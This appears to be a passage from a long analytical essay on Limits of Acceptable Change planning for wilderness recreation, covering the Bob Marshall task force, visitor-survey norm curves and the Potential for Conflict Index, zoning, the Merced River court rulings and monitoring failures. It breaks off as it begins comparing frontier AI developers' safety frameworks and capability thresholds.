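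A measurable quantity may be a poor basis for a standard if its desirable level keeps changing. Plant cover on a campsite varies naturally from year to year, but rangers can compare the site with untouched ground nearby and set a limit of, say, 50% loss. They can't make that comparison when air pollution slows the growth of every tree in a region. If the climate is also changing growth rates unpredictably, nobody can measure how fast the trees would have grown in clean air. Cole and Stankey call this kind of target chaotic and regard it as a critical limitation. Analysts of AI-assisted crime face a similar problem as they lose their baseline of crime without AI.

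Finally, the method doesn't work if the goals are equally important. Managers might want remote valleys to stay nearly pristine and visitors there never to meet a ranger. If they wrote a standard for each goal, and only regular patrols could keep the valleys pristine, they would have to decide which standard to break. LAC avoids this by requiring the goals to be ranked beforehand, but it has no procedure for ranking them when people disagree. McCool and Cole expect this to make the method harder to use outside protected areas, where there may be much less agreement about which goals matter most.

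## How did planners turn conflicting opinions into one standard?

The managers of the fictional Imagination Peaks could choose their own standards and then explain them to the public. In real wildernesses, outfitters, hikers and conservationists can fight a plan they dislike, so planners needed people with opposing interests to accept the same limit. Some planners brought these groups together to negotiate a limit. Others surveyed visitors and averaged their answers. Planners also divided land into zones so that people who wanted different things did not have to share a standard.

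### A task force in Montana

Planners first tried the nine steps of LAC on real land in the Bob Marshall Wilderness Complex in western Montana. The complex consists of three adjoining wildernesses covering about 1.5 million acres, managed by five ranger districts in four national forests. *Recreation management in the Bob Marshall Wilderness Complex* (Ashor, 1985) lists its problems by the early 1980s, including worn campsites, overgrazed meadows, declining fishing, and conflicts between backpackers and people on horseback. More than 50 commercial outfitters led trips into the area. The Forest Service had finished a management plan in 1972 after two years of work, but hardly used it.

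Jerry Stokes, the Forest Service officer who started the new effort, wanted the public to help write the plan instead of commenting on a finished draft. He used transactive planning, a theory published in 1973 by the planner John Friedmann, in which planners and citizens meet face to face and learn from each other before they act. Planners bring what Friedmann called processed knowledge, such as maps and measurements, while citizens bring personal knowledge, such as where horses have stripped a meadow and which rules local people will tolerate.

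Planners could not rely on research alone, partly because people disagreed over values. Krumpe (2000) points out in *The Role of Science in Wilderness Planning* that scientists also disagree about some causes and effects, such as whether stocking lakes with fish makes a wilderness less natural. Groups outside the agency can often stop it from carrying out a plan, even though the agency has the legal authority to decide. Krumpe and McCool (1997) add in *Role of public involvement in the limits of acceptable change wilderness planning* that public involvement brings out the variety of values behind a plan.

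The task force had up to 40 members. Of the 37 people Ashor surveyed, 21 were citizens, 14 were managers and two were researchers. The citizens came from conservation groups such as the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, from horse-riding clubs, and from outfitters' associations. Three spoke for visitors who belonged to no organisation. Many had worked or travelled in the area for 20 or 30 years, and most joined to protect their own interests.

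Stokes invited people who could otherwise have blocked the plan through politics, the press or their influence over other visitors. This made practical sense because the 1972 plan had failed. But it meant that an invitation depended partly on a group's power to block the plan, which may not match how much the group stood to lose.

### Three years to an agreement

The work began in February 1982 with a two-day workshop, where researchers presented data on the area and participants then proposed indicators. The Forest Service hoped a citizen would lead the next stage, but nobody volunteered. In August, two parties of citizens and officials travelled the same route in opposite directions and met halfway to compare what they had seen.

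Progress then slowed inside the agency. Some officials thought the exercise unnecessary because a draft forest plan already contained directions for the wilderness. The last of the four forest supervisors did not sign the work plan until September 1983.

That month, the Forest Service hired Stephen McCool, a professor at the University of Montana, and Joseph Ashor, a graduate student there, to coordinate the process from outside the agency. They thought the task force met too rarely, so they set up local groups of about nine people in Missoula and Kalispell. A third group, in the small town of Lincoln, met six times in two months to catch up. McCool and Cole recall that McCool trained all the participants in LAC, so the participants understood the order of the steps and how the Forest Service would use their answers.

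After the training, people still saw the method differently. In May 1984 Ashor asked members which of the nine steps were most critical. Citizens most often put listing issues and concerns first, while the researchers who developed LAC stressed choosing indicators and setting standards, among other steps. Ashor concludes that the citizens had not yet fully grasped the method. Their answer may instead show that they understood it well, because a harm that nobody lists in step 1 is unlikely to get a standard.

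In April 1984 about 37 people met to discuss the proposed standards. They broadly accepted the range offered for every indicator except the area of bare ground within any five acres. Most outfitters ran large, permanent camps with corrals and feared they could not comply. A volunteer committee took up the problem and reported in June that nobody could make a sensible choice without more data on the camps. After staff collected the data, the task force was able to agree.

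When 35 members met on 26 January 1985, nobody liked any of the proposed limits on damaged trees around campsites. A citizen suggested a new limit, and the others adopted it. A survey asking people to rate the existing proposals would not have produced this option.

By the end of that meeting the task force had reached a consensus on all the indicators and standards. Consensus meant that each group could accept the result, even if grudgingly. The standards differed between four zones and covered, among other things, bare ground, damaged trees and encounters with other parties. They were only recommendations, because managers kept the final decision. The Forest Service approved the plan in April 1987, more than five years after the first workshop. Monitoring later found that encounters stayed within the standards but the number of damaged campsites did not, according to *Recreation management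 in the Bob Marshall, Great Bear, and Scapegoat Wilderness*.

### What the participants thought of it

Ashor tested whether the process had produced dialogue and learning, not whether the standards were good. In the spring of 1984, 36 members, about 90% of the task force, rated a series of statements on a five-point scale. All agreed that members had learned from each other about most aspects of the planning. About 92% agreed that participants accepted other people's right to express opposing views, but only 53% agreed that participants accepted the views themselves.

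Ashor asked people who had just helped plan the Rattlesnake wilderness, north of Missoula, to respond to similar statements. The Forest Service had held workshops and collected comments there, but had not formed a task force. Of the 50 people who received the questionnaire, 35 replied. Ashor ranked all the answers together, from most to least favourable, so a lower average rank means a more favourable opinion. Two groups with the same opinions would each have an average rank of about 35.

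| What the statements tested | Bob Marshall, average rank | Rattlesnake, average rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 28.4 | 42.2 | 0.002 |
| Mutual learning | 23.7 | 46.6 | below 0.001 |
| Citizens' ability to guide decisions | 33.6 | 34.4 | 0.44 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups held the same opinions. The task force clearly reported more dialogue and learning, but not more ability to guide decisions. The two groups gave the same average rating to how well the process had represented everyone's views. Rattlesnake participants were, if anything, more confident that their process could win popular support.

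Ashor suggests that the task force would have rated its influence more highly after finishing its work. This is plausible, since the Rattlesnake participants had already finished, while the task force would not agree on its standards for about another eight months. Seven citizens interviewed in early 1985 were more positive. But Ashor had chosen respected members who had missed at most one major meeting, so people who had lost patience with the process were unlikely to be included.

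Ashor was also paid to help run the process that the thesis evaluated, and McCool supervised the thesis. The two wildernesses had different problems and participants, so it is hard to credit the task force for the whole difference. The study is good evidence that most members felt they had learned from their opponents, but much weaker evidence that other wildernesses would get the same result.

### Who was not in the room

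Ashor acknowledges that backpackers who belonged to no organisation lacked adequate representation. In 1982, three volunteers held public meetings for these visitors, and about 50 people came to each. But apart from the volunteers, nobody who attended would commit to years of planning. In the survey, 28% of the task force disagreed that all interests had been adequately represented at the major meetings. People who had never visited the wilderness but wanted it left alone depended on the conservation groups to speak for them.

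The number of people each interest sent could also affect a meeting that took no votes. In June 1984, nine outfitters and guides attended, when only two or three had come to earlier meetings. Other members resented this because they had assumed that each interest could send only two or three people. The coordinators reminded everyone of this informal rule before the next meeting.

Some opinions had little chance of influencing the result. In the first year, almost all the citizens rejected limits on visitor numbers and compulsory permits. When one member proposed fees and limits for people travelling without an outfitter, another rebuked the speaker for raising a subject not on the agenda. Ashor records that most of the task force did not regard the member who made the proposal as "authentic", one of the qualities the study used to measure dialogue. Yet most of the outfitters present partly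 agreed with the proposal, because the Forest Service already regulated their trips heavily. A group can reach consensus more easily if it treats awkward proposals as improper.

Stankey thinks the task force probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which Congress intended to stop agencies from inappropriately excluding some interests when they take advice. An agency can charter an advisory group under the act, but Stankey finds the procedure mechanical and complains that officials use the law as an excuse to avoid such groups. Some managers also feared that sharing the discussion meant giving up responsibility for the decision. Stankey replies that agencies hold only the authority the public has delegated to them, and that they keep it when they listen to more people.

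Participants may not even agree on whether they have reached a consensus. For *Building consensus*, McCool, Guthrie and Smith (2000) interviewed people about two public involvement processes in Montana's Bitterroot National Forest. Most could "live with" the agency's decision, but some could not. The interviewees also disagreed about whether there had been a consensus.

Innes (2004) defends consensus building against critics who blame it for failures like these, arguing that they often cite cases where the conditions for genuine dialogue were missing. *Consensus Building* reports that documented cases show many good outcomes when those conditions are present. This is a fair answer if planners can check the conditions beforehand. If they decide that the dialogue was not genuine only after it has failed, no failure could count against the theory.

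Some also worry that a group that must satisfy everyone will choose the weakest standards, so that nobody has to change. Supporters answer that the wilderness plans made this way set standards stricter than existing conditions. The outfitters in the Bob Marshall accepted a limit on bare ground that they had at first opposed. McCool and Cole think that without the task force, the Forest Service would probably still have been writing the plan in the late 1990s, or defending it against appeals and lawsuits. They may be right, but their claim can't be tested, and McCool had run the process.

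### Averaging the answers to a survey

A survey can reach people who would never join a task force. To set a standard for crowding, a researcher asks visitors how acceptable it would be to meet no other parties in a day, then 4, then 8, and so on. Visitors answer on a scale from −4 (very unacceptable) to +4 (very acceptable). The researcher averages the ratings for each number of meetings and plots the averages as a norm curve, which usually falls as the number of meetings rises. The point where the curve crosses zero is the most crowding that visitors find acceptable on average, and planners often propose it as the standard.

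Robert Manning and colleagues used this method in the 1990s at Delicate Arch, a rock formation in Arches National Park in Utah. They showed visitors photographs of the arch with between 0 and 108 people around it. The average rating fell to zero at about 28 people, and the park adopted a standard of 30 people at one time.

At a cut-off of zero, visitors on average find the conditions neither acceptable nor unacceptable. A park could instead require an average rating of +2, which would mean a stricter limit and fewer visitors. Krumpe also complains that planners commonly take questions on topics such as perceived crowding out of their original studies and use them as indicators.

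Averaging can hide disagreement between groups. Suppose 50 anglers who want solitude and 50 members of walking clubs rate the number of other parties they might meet in a day. For simplicity, everyone within each group gives the same rating.

| Parties met in a day | Anglers | Walkers | Average | Potential for Conflict Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | +3 | +1.5 | 0 |
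| 8 | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 12 | −3 | +1 | −1 | 0.25 |
| 16 | −4 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −4 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

The anglers' curve crosses zero at 4 meetings, the walkers' at 16, and the pooled curve at 8, a limit that neither group holds. Eight might still be a reasonable compromise, but the anglers and walkers have not agreed to it. They also have not heard each other's reasons, as members of a task force could.

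The average also depends on how strongly people feel. If the anglers rated 8 meetings at −4 instead of −2, the pooled curve would cross zero between 6 and 7, even though their own limit would still be 4. This may be fair, since they would have more to lose. But it also rewards people for exaggerating, if they know how the planners will use their answers.

### Measuring how far people disagree

In 2003 Michael Manfredo, Jerry Vaske and Tara Teel published the Potential for Conflict Index, which summarises how far people disagree about an average rating. To calculate it, add up all the positive ratings to get A. Then add up all the negative ratings, ignoring the minus signs, to get U. If n people answer on a scale from −m to +m, the index is:

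$$PCI = \left(1 - \frac{|A-U|}{A+U}\right) \times \frac{A+U}{nm}$$

The first factor measures how evenly the two sides balance, and the second measures how strong the ratings are as a share of the maximum. The formula simplifies to twice the smaller of A and U, divided by nm. The index is 0 when nobody disagrees about whether the condition is acceptable, and 1 when half the people give the highest rating and the other half give the lowest.

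At 8 meetings, the 50 walkers contribute 50 × 2 = 100 to A, and the 50 anglers contribute 100 to U. The largest possible total is 100 × 4 = 400, so the index is 2 × 100 ÷ 400 = 0.50. This is the highest value in the table, and it occurs at the limit set by the pooled curve. The average at 8 meetings is zero, as it would be if all 100 visitors were indifferent, so a planner who looked only at the curve could not distinguish the two cases. The index does differ, because it would be zero if everyone were indifferent.

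The index can also be applied to Ashor's survey by scoring answers from −2 to +2. For the statement that all interests had adequate representation at major meetings, the positive ratings total 26 and the negative ratings 12. With 36 respondents, the index is 24 ÷ 72, or 0.33. For the statement that participants accepted others' right to express opposing views, it is only 0.03. The task force therefore agreed more about how members treated opposing views than about whether all interests were adequately represented.

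A low index doesn't show that a limit is harmless. If 10 visitors out of 100 give a condition the worst possible rating and the other 90 approve of it, the index is only 0.20, even though those 10 could be the only people harmed. In 2010 Vaske and other colleagues published a revised index based on the differences between pairs of respondents, but it is still a single number, so a planner has to plot each group separately to learn who objects and why.

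### Whose answers the curve averages

The limit also depends on who answers the survey. The pooled curve crosses zero at about 5 meetings if 80 of the 100 respondents are anglers and at about 13 if 80 are walkers, even though nobody has changed their mind. A survey on summer weekends may reach mostly walkers, while one on autumn weekdays may reach mostly anglers. Sampling visitors in proportion to their numbers makes the survey representative of current use, but it gives the larger group more influence over the limit.

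As with the satisfaction surveys, some of the most sensitive people may have already left. Suppose half the anglers stop visiting the valley because it is too crowded. A new survey of the remaining 25 anglers and 50 walkers would put the limit at almost 11 meetings instead of 8. If managers then allowed 11, more anglers might leave, and the next survey would support an even higher limit. This could happen even if each survey accurately recorded what visitors thought at the time.

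Visitors who keep coming may also adapt. A newcomer who meets 12 parties on a first trip may come to see 12 as normal and rate it acceptable in the next survey. The norm curve would then follow conditions in the valley, even though it was meant to set a limit on them. Rangers face the same problem when they judge a campsite only against its condition last year.

Defenders of surveys can reply that people may come to enjoy a busier valley. To find people who stopped visiting, researchers can write to those on old permit lists or survey the general public. They can also ask the same questions every few years to see whether the norm has changed. These checks help planners find out why a curve has shifted, but they don't determine whether the old or the new norm deserves protection, or how to combine the limits of groups that still disagree.

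A survey could have found the unaffiliated backpackers missing from the Bob Marshall task force and estimated how many there were. But survey respondents can only rate the conditions on the questionnaire, and have no chance to learn what a limit would cost an outfitter. Planners could use a survey to check whose opinions a task force is missing, and leave the negotiation to the task force, whose members can question each other.

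### Different standards in different places

Zoning avoids some disagreements by giving opposed groups different places. Suppose the anglers and walkers have two similar valleys, and each party meets one in five of the other parties in its valley that day. Under a single standard of 8 meetings, each valley can take about 40 parties, or 80 in total. If managers instead set a standard of 4 in one valley and 16 in the other, the valleys can take about 20 and 80 parties, or 100 in total. Each valley then meets the standard of the group it is meant for.

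But solitude takes a lot of land. If 50 parties of anglers and 50 of walkers arrive, only 20 of the angling parties fit in the quiet valley. The other 30 have to join the walkers, where they may meet 16 parties a day, or stay at home. To give all the anglers the quiet they wanted, managers would have to give them more land per person than the walkers, which the walkers might reasonably question.

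In the Bob Marshall, the task force negotiated the zones as well as the standards. In April 1984, seven citizens joined managers to draw two maps, one with as much pristine land as possible and one with as much recreation as possible. The citizens then helped their organisations draw maps, and four groups did so, including the Montana Wilderness Association and two chapters of a horse riders' association. Managers compared the four maps, marked where they differed, and combined them with their own map of current conditions.

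This narrowed the dispute to the places where people's maps differed. Those who held incompatible views of wilderness could often still agree about a particular valley. By the end of the meeting in January 1985, the task force had agreed on all but a few areas.

Then task force members noticed that five outfitters had base camps in the most pristine zone, and seven more had camps in the next most pristine. The newly approved standards would make it difficult for these businesses to carry on as before. The task force appointed a committee of seven citizens and two managers to make recommendations. The committee met the affected outfitters in March, and those in the most pristine zone were receptive to most of its proposals. Zoning had narrowed the disagreement from standards for the whole wilderness to the zones that contained these 12 camps.

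McCool and Cole report that some people object to zoning in principle, arguing that there is only one wilderness in law, so managers may not divide it into better and worse parts. McCool and Cole answer that Congress also told agencies to protect the values for which each wilderness was established, and that zones help do this by stopping damage from spreading. Without zones, managers who restrict camping in a worn area may push campers into an untouched one. But a zone can also become an excuse to neglect the busy places, particularly if the people who care most about damage have moved elsewhere.

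Zoning works best when a harm stays where it occurs and people can choose which zone to enter. The damage to a trampled campsite stays in one zone, but noise from a plane flying to the wilderness airstrip at Schafer Meadows can disturb people in several zones before it lands. Zoning also fails to satisfy people who object to a harm wherever it happens. For example, banning commercial camps from one valley does little for someone who wants none anywhere in the wilderness.

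## Where did the monitored limits fail?

A standard protects a place only if staff measure conditions there and act in time. In Yosemite National Park, managers took years to adopt any standards, and a court then found that their plan allowed them to wait until damage occurred before acting. In two wildernesses in the northern Rocky Mountains, managers measured conditions and found that many violated the standards, but they often responded with little more than advice to campers.

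### A river plan without limits

In 1987 Congress placed the Merced River, which flows through Yosemite Valley, under the Wild and Scenic Rivers Act. The Act requires the managing agency to "protect and enhance" the qualities that make a river special, such as its scenery and wildlife. Other uses may continue if they are consistent with this. Congress had in effect chosen the ultimately constraining goal, which planners using LAC often have to choose for themselves. The agency also had three years to write a plan addressing "user capacities", which federal guidelines interpret as the kinds and amounts of public use that the river can sustain without damage to those qualities.

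The park already had a general plan from 1980. Planners then equated a park's capacity with that of its facilities, according to the National Park Service's *Purpose of and Need for the Project* (2005). They wanted fewer facilities in Yosemite Valley than already existed. They also gave the park five goals, including less crowding and more enjoyment for visitors. The National Park Service admits that these goals conflict and can't all be fully achieved, but holds that managers may not emphasise any one to the exclusion of the others. Under LAC, managers must rank conflicting goals before they set a standard.

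The Park Service finished its river plan in 2000, about nine years late and under a court order. The planners adopted VERP, the national parks' version of LAC, but gave only examples of possible indicators and standards. They expected to take about five years to implement it fully. Two campaign groups, Friends of Yosemite Valley and Mariposans for Environmentally Responsible Growth, challenged the plan in court.

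In 2003 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that the plan needed "specific measurable limits on use". An example of a standard does not bind managers, because they can always say they would have chosen a different one. The judges suggested using temporary limits while the Park Service developed its monitoring, and in 2004 they clarified that the whole plan was invalid.

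The revised 2005 plan set standards for ten indicators. Managers would apply interim limits for five years while they tested these. Most of the interim limits matched the existing level of facilities, including parking spaces and overnight lodging. Managers would admit 92 buses a day to the valley, about as many as came at peak periods in the mid-1990s. They could add 163 campsites, bringing the total to 638, still fewer than in 1987. The Park Service did not say whether it would keep the new system after the five years.

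Planners had also considered two versions of the plan that capped annual visits. One set the cap at 3.27 million, the number of visits in 1987. The other set it at 5.32 million, which may have been too loose to protect anything, because visits could have grown 27% beyond the 1996 record of 4.19 million before managers turned anyone away.

### A yellow light with no duty to stop

The campaigners challenged the new plan too, and in March 2008 they won again. Judge Kim McLane Wardlaw (2008), writing for the court in *Friends of Yosemite Valley v. Kempthorne*, held that the monitoring system was unlawful because it required managers to act only after degradation had occurred.

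The Park Service had compared its system to a traffic light. When monitoring showed conditions approaching a standard, the light would turn yellow, and managers might act before conditions got worse. The agency said it had set the standards conservatively, so conditions could violate one without yet harming the river. It also claimed to choose only indicators that could give early warning.

Wardlaw replied that an indicator that could give an early warning might not do so in practice. The plan also said only that a warning "may call for" action, which gave little assurance that anyone would act. The Park Service needed standards that would trigger action before the river deteriorated.

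How conservative a standard has to be depends on how quickly conditions can change and how quickly managers can respond. Suppose a riverside meadow suffers unacceptable damage once visitors' unofficial paths cover 1,000 m². The paths spread by 60 m² a year, rangers measure them every three years, and closing them takes another year. A standard of 900 m² looks cautious. But rangers could measure 890 m², do nothing, and find 1,070 m² at the next check. To be sure of acting in time, managers have to allow for four years of growth, or 240 m², so the standard can be no higher than 760 m². In general:

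$$S \le H - g(m + r)$$

Here S is the standard, H is the level at which unacceptable harm begins, g is the fastest growth managers expect in a year, m is the number of years between checks, and r is the number of years managers need to respond. If growth is fast enough, as on a new campsite, no standard above zero will work, and managers have to keep people out from the start. The same calculation applies to other limits that people check at intervals, including a capability threshold for an AI model.

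The interim limits failed for a different reason. The Park Service argued that Yosemite Valley had more parking spaces, rooms and campsites in 1987, when Congress judged the river worth protecting, so no one should assume that today's lower levels would harm the river. Wardlaw found no legal authority for presuming that the 1987 levels were safe. The Park Service also had a duty to deal with past damage, which a limit at current levels would leave in place. As evidence of that damage, the opinion lists facilities in the river corridor, including swimming pools, tennis courts, an ice rink and a golf course. Managers could still base a limit on current use, but they would have to explain why that level protects the river.

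The court also objected that planners had added indicators for the amount of use without reconsidering the kinds of use. The number of people a riverbank can withstand depends on what they do there.

The Park Service had also given the public little choice. All three of its proposals relied on VERP, and their limits for the first five years were nearly identical. One of the agency's lawyers had advised against analysing VERP alone. Notes from the agency's meetings record the remark that "VERP is just a set of words" and that the public expected the agency to consider other systems. The campaigners were therefore disputing the method as well as the level of the standards, and the plan gave them no way to compare methods.

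### What the court left open

The court did not reject monitored limits in general. Wardlaw wrote that a monitoring system is not inherently reactive, and that the Park Service did not have to cap visitor numbers. She also corrected the lower court, which had wanted a permanent method. Managers could change their method as new scientific evidence appeared, as long as they had an adequate one in place in the meantime.

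It is less clear what would have satisfied the judges. They required the Park Service to "describe an actual level of visitor use" that would not harm the river, but they did not require a headcount. Perhaps managers could have estimated how much use would keep conditions within the standards, and then enforced the standards rather than the estimate. That would combine LAC with the carrying capacity it was meant to replace. Several of the researchers who defended numerical capacities in 2010 wanted a similar combination.

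The law was also unusually strict. The federal guidelines interpret the Wild and Scenic Rivers Act as a policy of nondegradation and enhancement, whereas LAC normally lets conditions worsen until they reach the standard. A park without such a law might be free to accept some decline. But the court's objection to the yellow light doesn't depend on the statute, because a warning is of little use if nobody has to respond to it.

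The park has had quotas since the 1970s for overnight visitors who start from wilderness trailheads, and these stayed in force throughout the dispute. They cover 51 of the 81 miles of river that the Park Service manages, but not the crowded valley, where most of the disputed facilities were. The court called the quotas a step in the right direction, but the Park Service had already relied on them in defending the plan of 2000. The lower court had blocked large parts of nine projects along the river until the agency had a valid plan. The two sides agreed on a deadline of September 2009 for that plan, almost 22 years after Congress had protected the river.

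### Ten years in the Bob Marshall

The 1987 Bob Marshall plan had numerical standards from the start, and the people most affected had agreed to them. Greg Warren, who managed recreation for one of the area's national forests, reviewed its first ten years in McCool and Cole's 1997 proceedings.

Staff had 11 monitoring tasks, including four general inventories and seven checks against a standard. They completed only four of the 11 as planned and had incomplete information on the rest. Warren judged conditions against four of the seven standards and found that they mostly met two, partly met one and did not meet one. Staff had collected much of the data without a rigorous sampling design, so even these findings may not hold for the wilderness as a whole.

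| Standard | Result by 1997 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Marshall: meetings with other parties | Generally met | None needed |
| Bob Marshall: number of damaged campsites | Exceeded, mainly in busier zones and at lakes | Advice to campers, restoration of some sites, and a ban on tying or grazing livestock within 200 feet of lakes |
| Bob Marshall: aircraft landings at Schafer Meadows | Exceeded in the rafting season, mostly in May and June | None reported |
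| Selway-Bitterroot: campsites and meetings | More than 120 places exceeded at least one standard | Some districts acted firmly, others did not |

Rangers in the Bob Marshall responded to damage from recreation mainly by teaching visitors to camp without leaving traces. They also removed fire rings and replanted worn ground. These were reasonable first steps, but after ten years the signs of human use were still increasing in some places. The worst places were within a day's travel of a trailhead, at lakes or along rivers.

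Total use had probably fallen over the same period. Managers estimated 207,000 visitor-days in 1986 and 191,000 in 1996, counting every 12 hours of a visit as one day. A manager who looked only at the total would have concluded that pressure on the land was easing, even though the campsite counts showed damage.

In 1997, a decade after the plan took effect, firmer measures were still only proposals. Managers wanted to lower the limit of 35 livestock per party, require campers to contain their fires in pans or on fire blankets, and remove some outfitters' hunting camps from congested areas. They also proposed keeping the existing standards rather than solving the problem by relaxing them.

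Meanwhile, the outfitters wanted to expand and asked managers to review a 1980 freeze on new commercial services. Yet in the mid-1990s they used an average of only 18,200 of the 30,000 days of service that the plan allotted them each year. They could have expanded by almost two-thirds without exceeding the allotment, even though many places already had more campsites than the standards allowed. Staying within the allotment therefore did not ensure that the standards were met.

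Other problems had no standard. The trail system was slowly shrinking because of poor maintenance and damage by horses and mules in wet weather, and the plan did not specifically address this. Managers successfully used education and special orders to deal with invasive weeds and with grizzly bears attracted by campers' food, even though no standard covered these problems. The campsites did have a standard, but it did not ensure that managers fixed them.

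### More than 120 violations in the Selway-Bitterroot

The Selway-Bitterroot Wilderness, on the border of Idaho and Montana, followed the Bob Marshall's example. Dan Ritter, who worked for one of its ranger districts, reports in McCool and Cole's proceedings that the plan took seven years, from 1985 to 1992, instead of the two that managers expected. It also took more than 40 meetings with a group of 20 to 30 citizens.

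The group borrowed its indicators, mainly campsite damage and meetings with other parties, from the Bob Marshall, partly because this was easier than inventing new ones. Rangers then spent three years learning how to measure them reliably. In the most pristine zone, visitors should meet no other parties 80% of the time. To check this, for example, someone has to decide which days to sample, which trails to walk, and whether a ranger at work meets as many people as a hiker does. Once rangers had reliable data, they struggled to store them in a form that managers could use.

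Managers in the Selway-Bitterroot eventually found more than 120 places that violated at least one standard. The plan did not specify whether a violation called for immediate action or further study, which Ritter compares to a red light or a yellow one, and managers disagreed. Some districts dealt with the sites aggressively, while others did not. The court in the Yosemite case had doubted that managers would respond to a warning, and in the Selway-Bitterroot they did not reliably respond even after conditions had passed the limit.

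The plan also made firm action difficult. It ranked responses from the mildest, such as education, to the harshest, such as closures and permits. Managers were generally not to use the harshest until milder ones had failed. At a group of lakes called Seven Lakes, managers restricted group sizes and told visitors where to camp and tie their horses, but avoided limiting the number of visitors. Ritter objects that a site may be badly damaged by the time managers have tried every mild measure. The ranking may also not match what visitors dislike. A hiker might rather get a permit at the trailhead and be free afterwards than follow many rules about where to sleep.

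This ranking probably affected the standards as well. Because the preferred response was education, which places almost no burden on visitors, the group hardly discussed what it would take to meet a strict standard. It put almost 98% of the wilderness in the most pristine zone, where no square mile may contain even one moderately damaged campsite. Under LAC, planners are supposed to identify the tradeoffs of such choices before anyone adopts a plan. But the Forest Service used an exemption to avoid a formal environmental assessment, which would have compared alternatives and their consequences. Skipping the assessment also left no official record of why the group had chosen its standards, so future managers may be unable to defend them.

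The group also found it hard to correct mistakes. It had drawn the zones from limited field data, and when later surveys cast doubt on some of its assumptions, managers and citizens were reluctant to change anything. The inventors of LAC had worried that managers would weaken standards whenever conditions violated them. But a standard that nobody will revise can also do harm if it rests on an inaccurate map or an indicator that measures the wrong thing.

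### Why managers did not act

The explanations come mostly from practitioners. In May 1997, 12 people with long experience of LAC and similar methods met in Montana to discuss what had gone wrong, and McCool and Cole summarised their views. Many had helped invent or apply the method, so they knew its problems first-hand but also had reason to blame their agencies rather than the method.

They complained first about money. Budgets were falling, and agencies kept asking staff to start new plans before the old ones had produced results in the field. McCool and Cole say they have no practical advice on this. A lack of money could plausibly explain thin monitoring and neglected trails, but it explains less about the Selway-Bitterroot, where districts that shared one plan responded to violations differently. A five-year schedule of the plan's costs did little to help there because it didn't establish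 which sites to deal with first.

The participants also blamed senior officials for lacking the political will to make necessary but controversial decisions. Closing a popular campsite angers people who know they are affected and can complain, while the benefit is spread among future visitors, many of whom will never know the site was at risk. McCool and Cole suggest that citizens who help write a plan may later defend it against such pressure. Involving citizens would also reduce the influence of groups used to dealing with officials privately, so those groups may resist it.

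A third cause was the separation of planning from fieldwork. In many agencies, senior staff write the plan, and junior or seasonal staff carry it out without knowing the reasons behind it. The Selway-Bitterroot's standard for meetings shows the risk. Its wording was simple, but rangers needed years to work out how to apply it. Stankey adds that when planning is treated as finished before management begins, planners also fail to learn from what happens in the field. Frequent staff changes make this worse.

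Forest Service managers also could not easily commission studies, because research belonged to a separate branch with its own priorities. Federally funded visitor surveys needed approval from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, but biological fieldwork did not. Managers could therefore study trampled plants more easily than they could find out what the public considered acceptable, even though a standard depends on both.

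Agencies also tended to neglect local knowledge. Stankey observes that scientists and technical staff often dismiss the experience of residents and visitors as anecdotal, which deprives planners of information and causes arguments over whose facts are true. Scientists' own knowledge sometimes had gaps too. Krumpe notes that little research had been done on how best to detect trampling by horses and mules, whether by soil hardness, hoof print depth or plant damage. An outfitter who has used a meadow for 20 years might know which of these changes first.

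McCool and Cole describe how biologists reconsidered which species was the dominant predator after tourists happened to see a killer whale attack a great white shark in 1997. One sighting can establish that something happens, but not how often. Local witnesses may also have an interest in the answer, as an outfitter does when the question is whether horses damage meadows. Planners can use witnesses' accounts to decide what to measure and then collect the data.

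The last obstacle was the Federal Advisory Committee Act. McCool and Cole explain that all members of a group advising a federal agency must be full-time federal employees unless the government charters the group. Forest Service officials in the Selway-Bitterroot learned of the law only around 1994, more than 20 years after it passed. They replaced the citizens' task force with open public meetings and paused the planning, which had not resumed by 1997. Many long-serving members felt unwanted and left, so the agency lost people who might have supported unpopular measures.

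The law was one reason for disbanding the group. Another was that its members had wanted a say in individual projects, which some officials thought inappropriate. The task force was not ideal, since, according to Ritter, several members lacked the trust of the people they were supposed to represent. Open meetings let outsiders speak, but they could not reproduce what the task force had learned in years of discussion.

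### What the method improved

The practitioners also reported successes. Before LAC, managers of the Selway-Bitterroot had little information about its condition. By 1997, managers there and in the Bob Marshall had a consistent way to measure campsites and meetings. The 120 violations are evidence of poor enforcement, but managers could count them only because they had standards and an inventory.

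McCool and Cole also credit the method with shifting attention from visitor numbers to conditions, protecting the least disturbed areas through zoning, and making it easier for outsiders to trace how managers reached a decision. They argue that genuine dialogue with the public made plans more likely to succeed, citing a 1995 evaluation of the Forest Service's experience by Lynn McCoy, Edwin Krumpe and Stewart Allen. Krumpe cites the same evaluation as evidence that agencies lost people's trust when they consulted them only for show. In the Selway-Bitterroot, years of discussion turned citizens with very different values into supporters of the wilderness and the agency. Managers in the Bob Marshall kept meeting with their citizens' group throughout the decade to share monitoring results and discuss how to respond.

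A few years later, Freimund and Cole also judged, in *Use Density, Visitor Experience, and Limiting Recreational Use in Wilderness*, that methods such as LAC had helped managers. But Cole was one of LAC's inventors, and these favourable judgments rest largely on the experience of people who worked with the method. Neither Warren nor Ritter compares a wilderness that used LAC with a similar one that did not, so we cannot tell how much worse the campsites would have become without it.

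McCool and Cole propose a more direct test: did managers reduce the damage while restricting visitors as little as possible? In the Bob Marshall, managers kept restrictions light but did not bring the number of campsites within the standards. In both wildernesses, access was often the ultimately constraining goal in practice. Managers avoided limiting the number of ordinary visitors even though conditions at many sites were worse than the standard allowed.

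## How are thresholds for frontier AI set today?

Frontier AI developers write their own thresholds, test their own models against them and decide whether to go ahead. Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 12 companies with such a framework. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now call for these frameworks but largely leave the acceptable level of risk to the developer.

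### What triggers action, and who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely mainly on capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. OpenAI also wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements.

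| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
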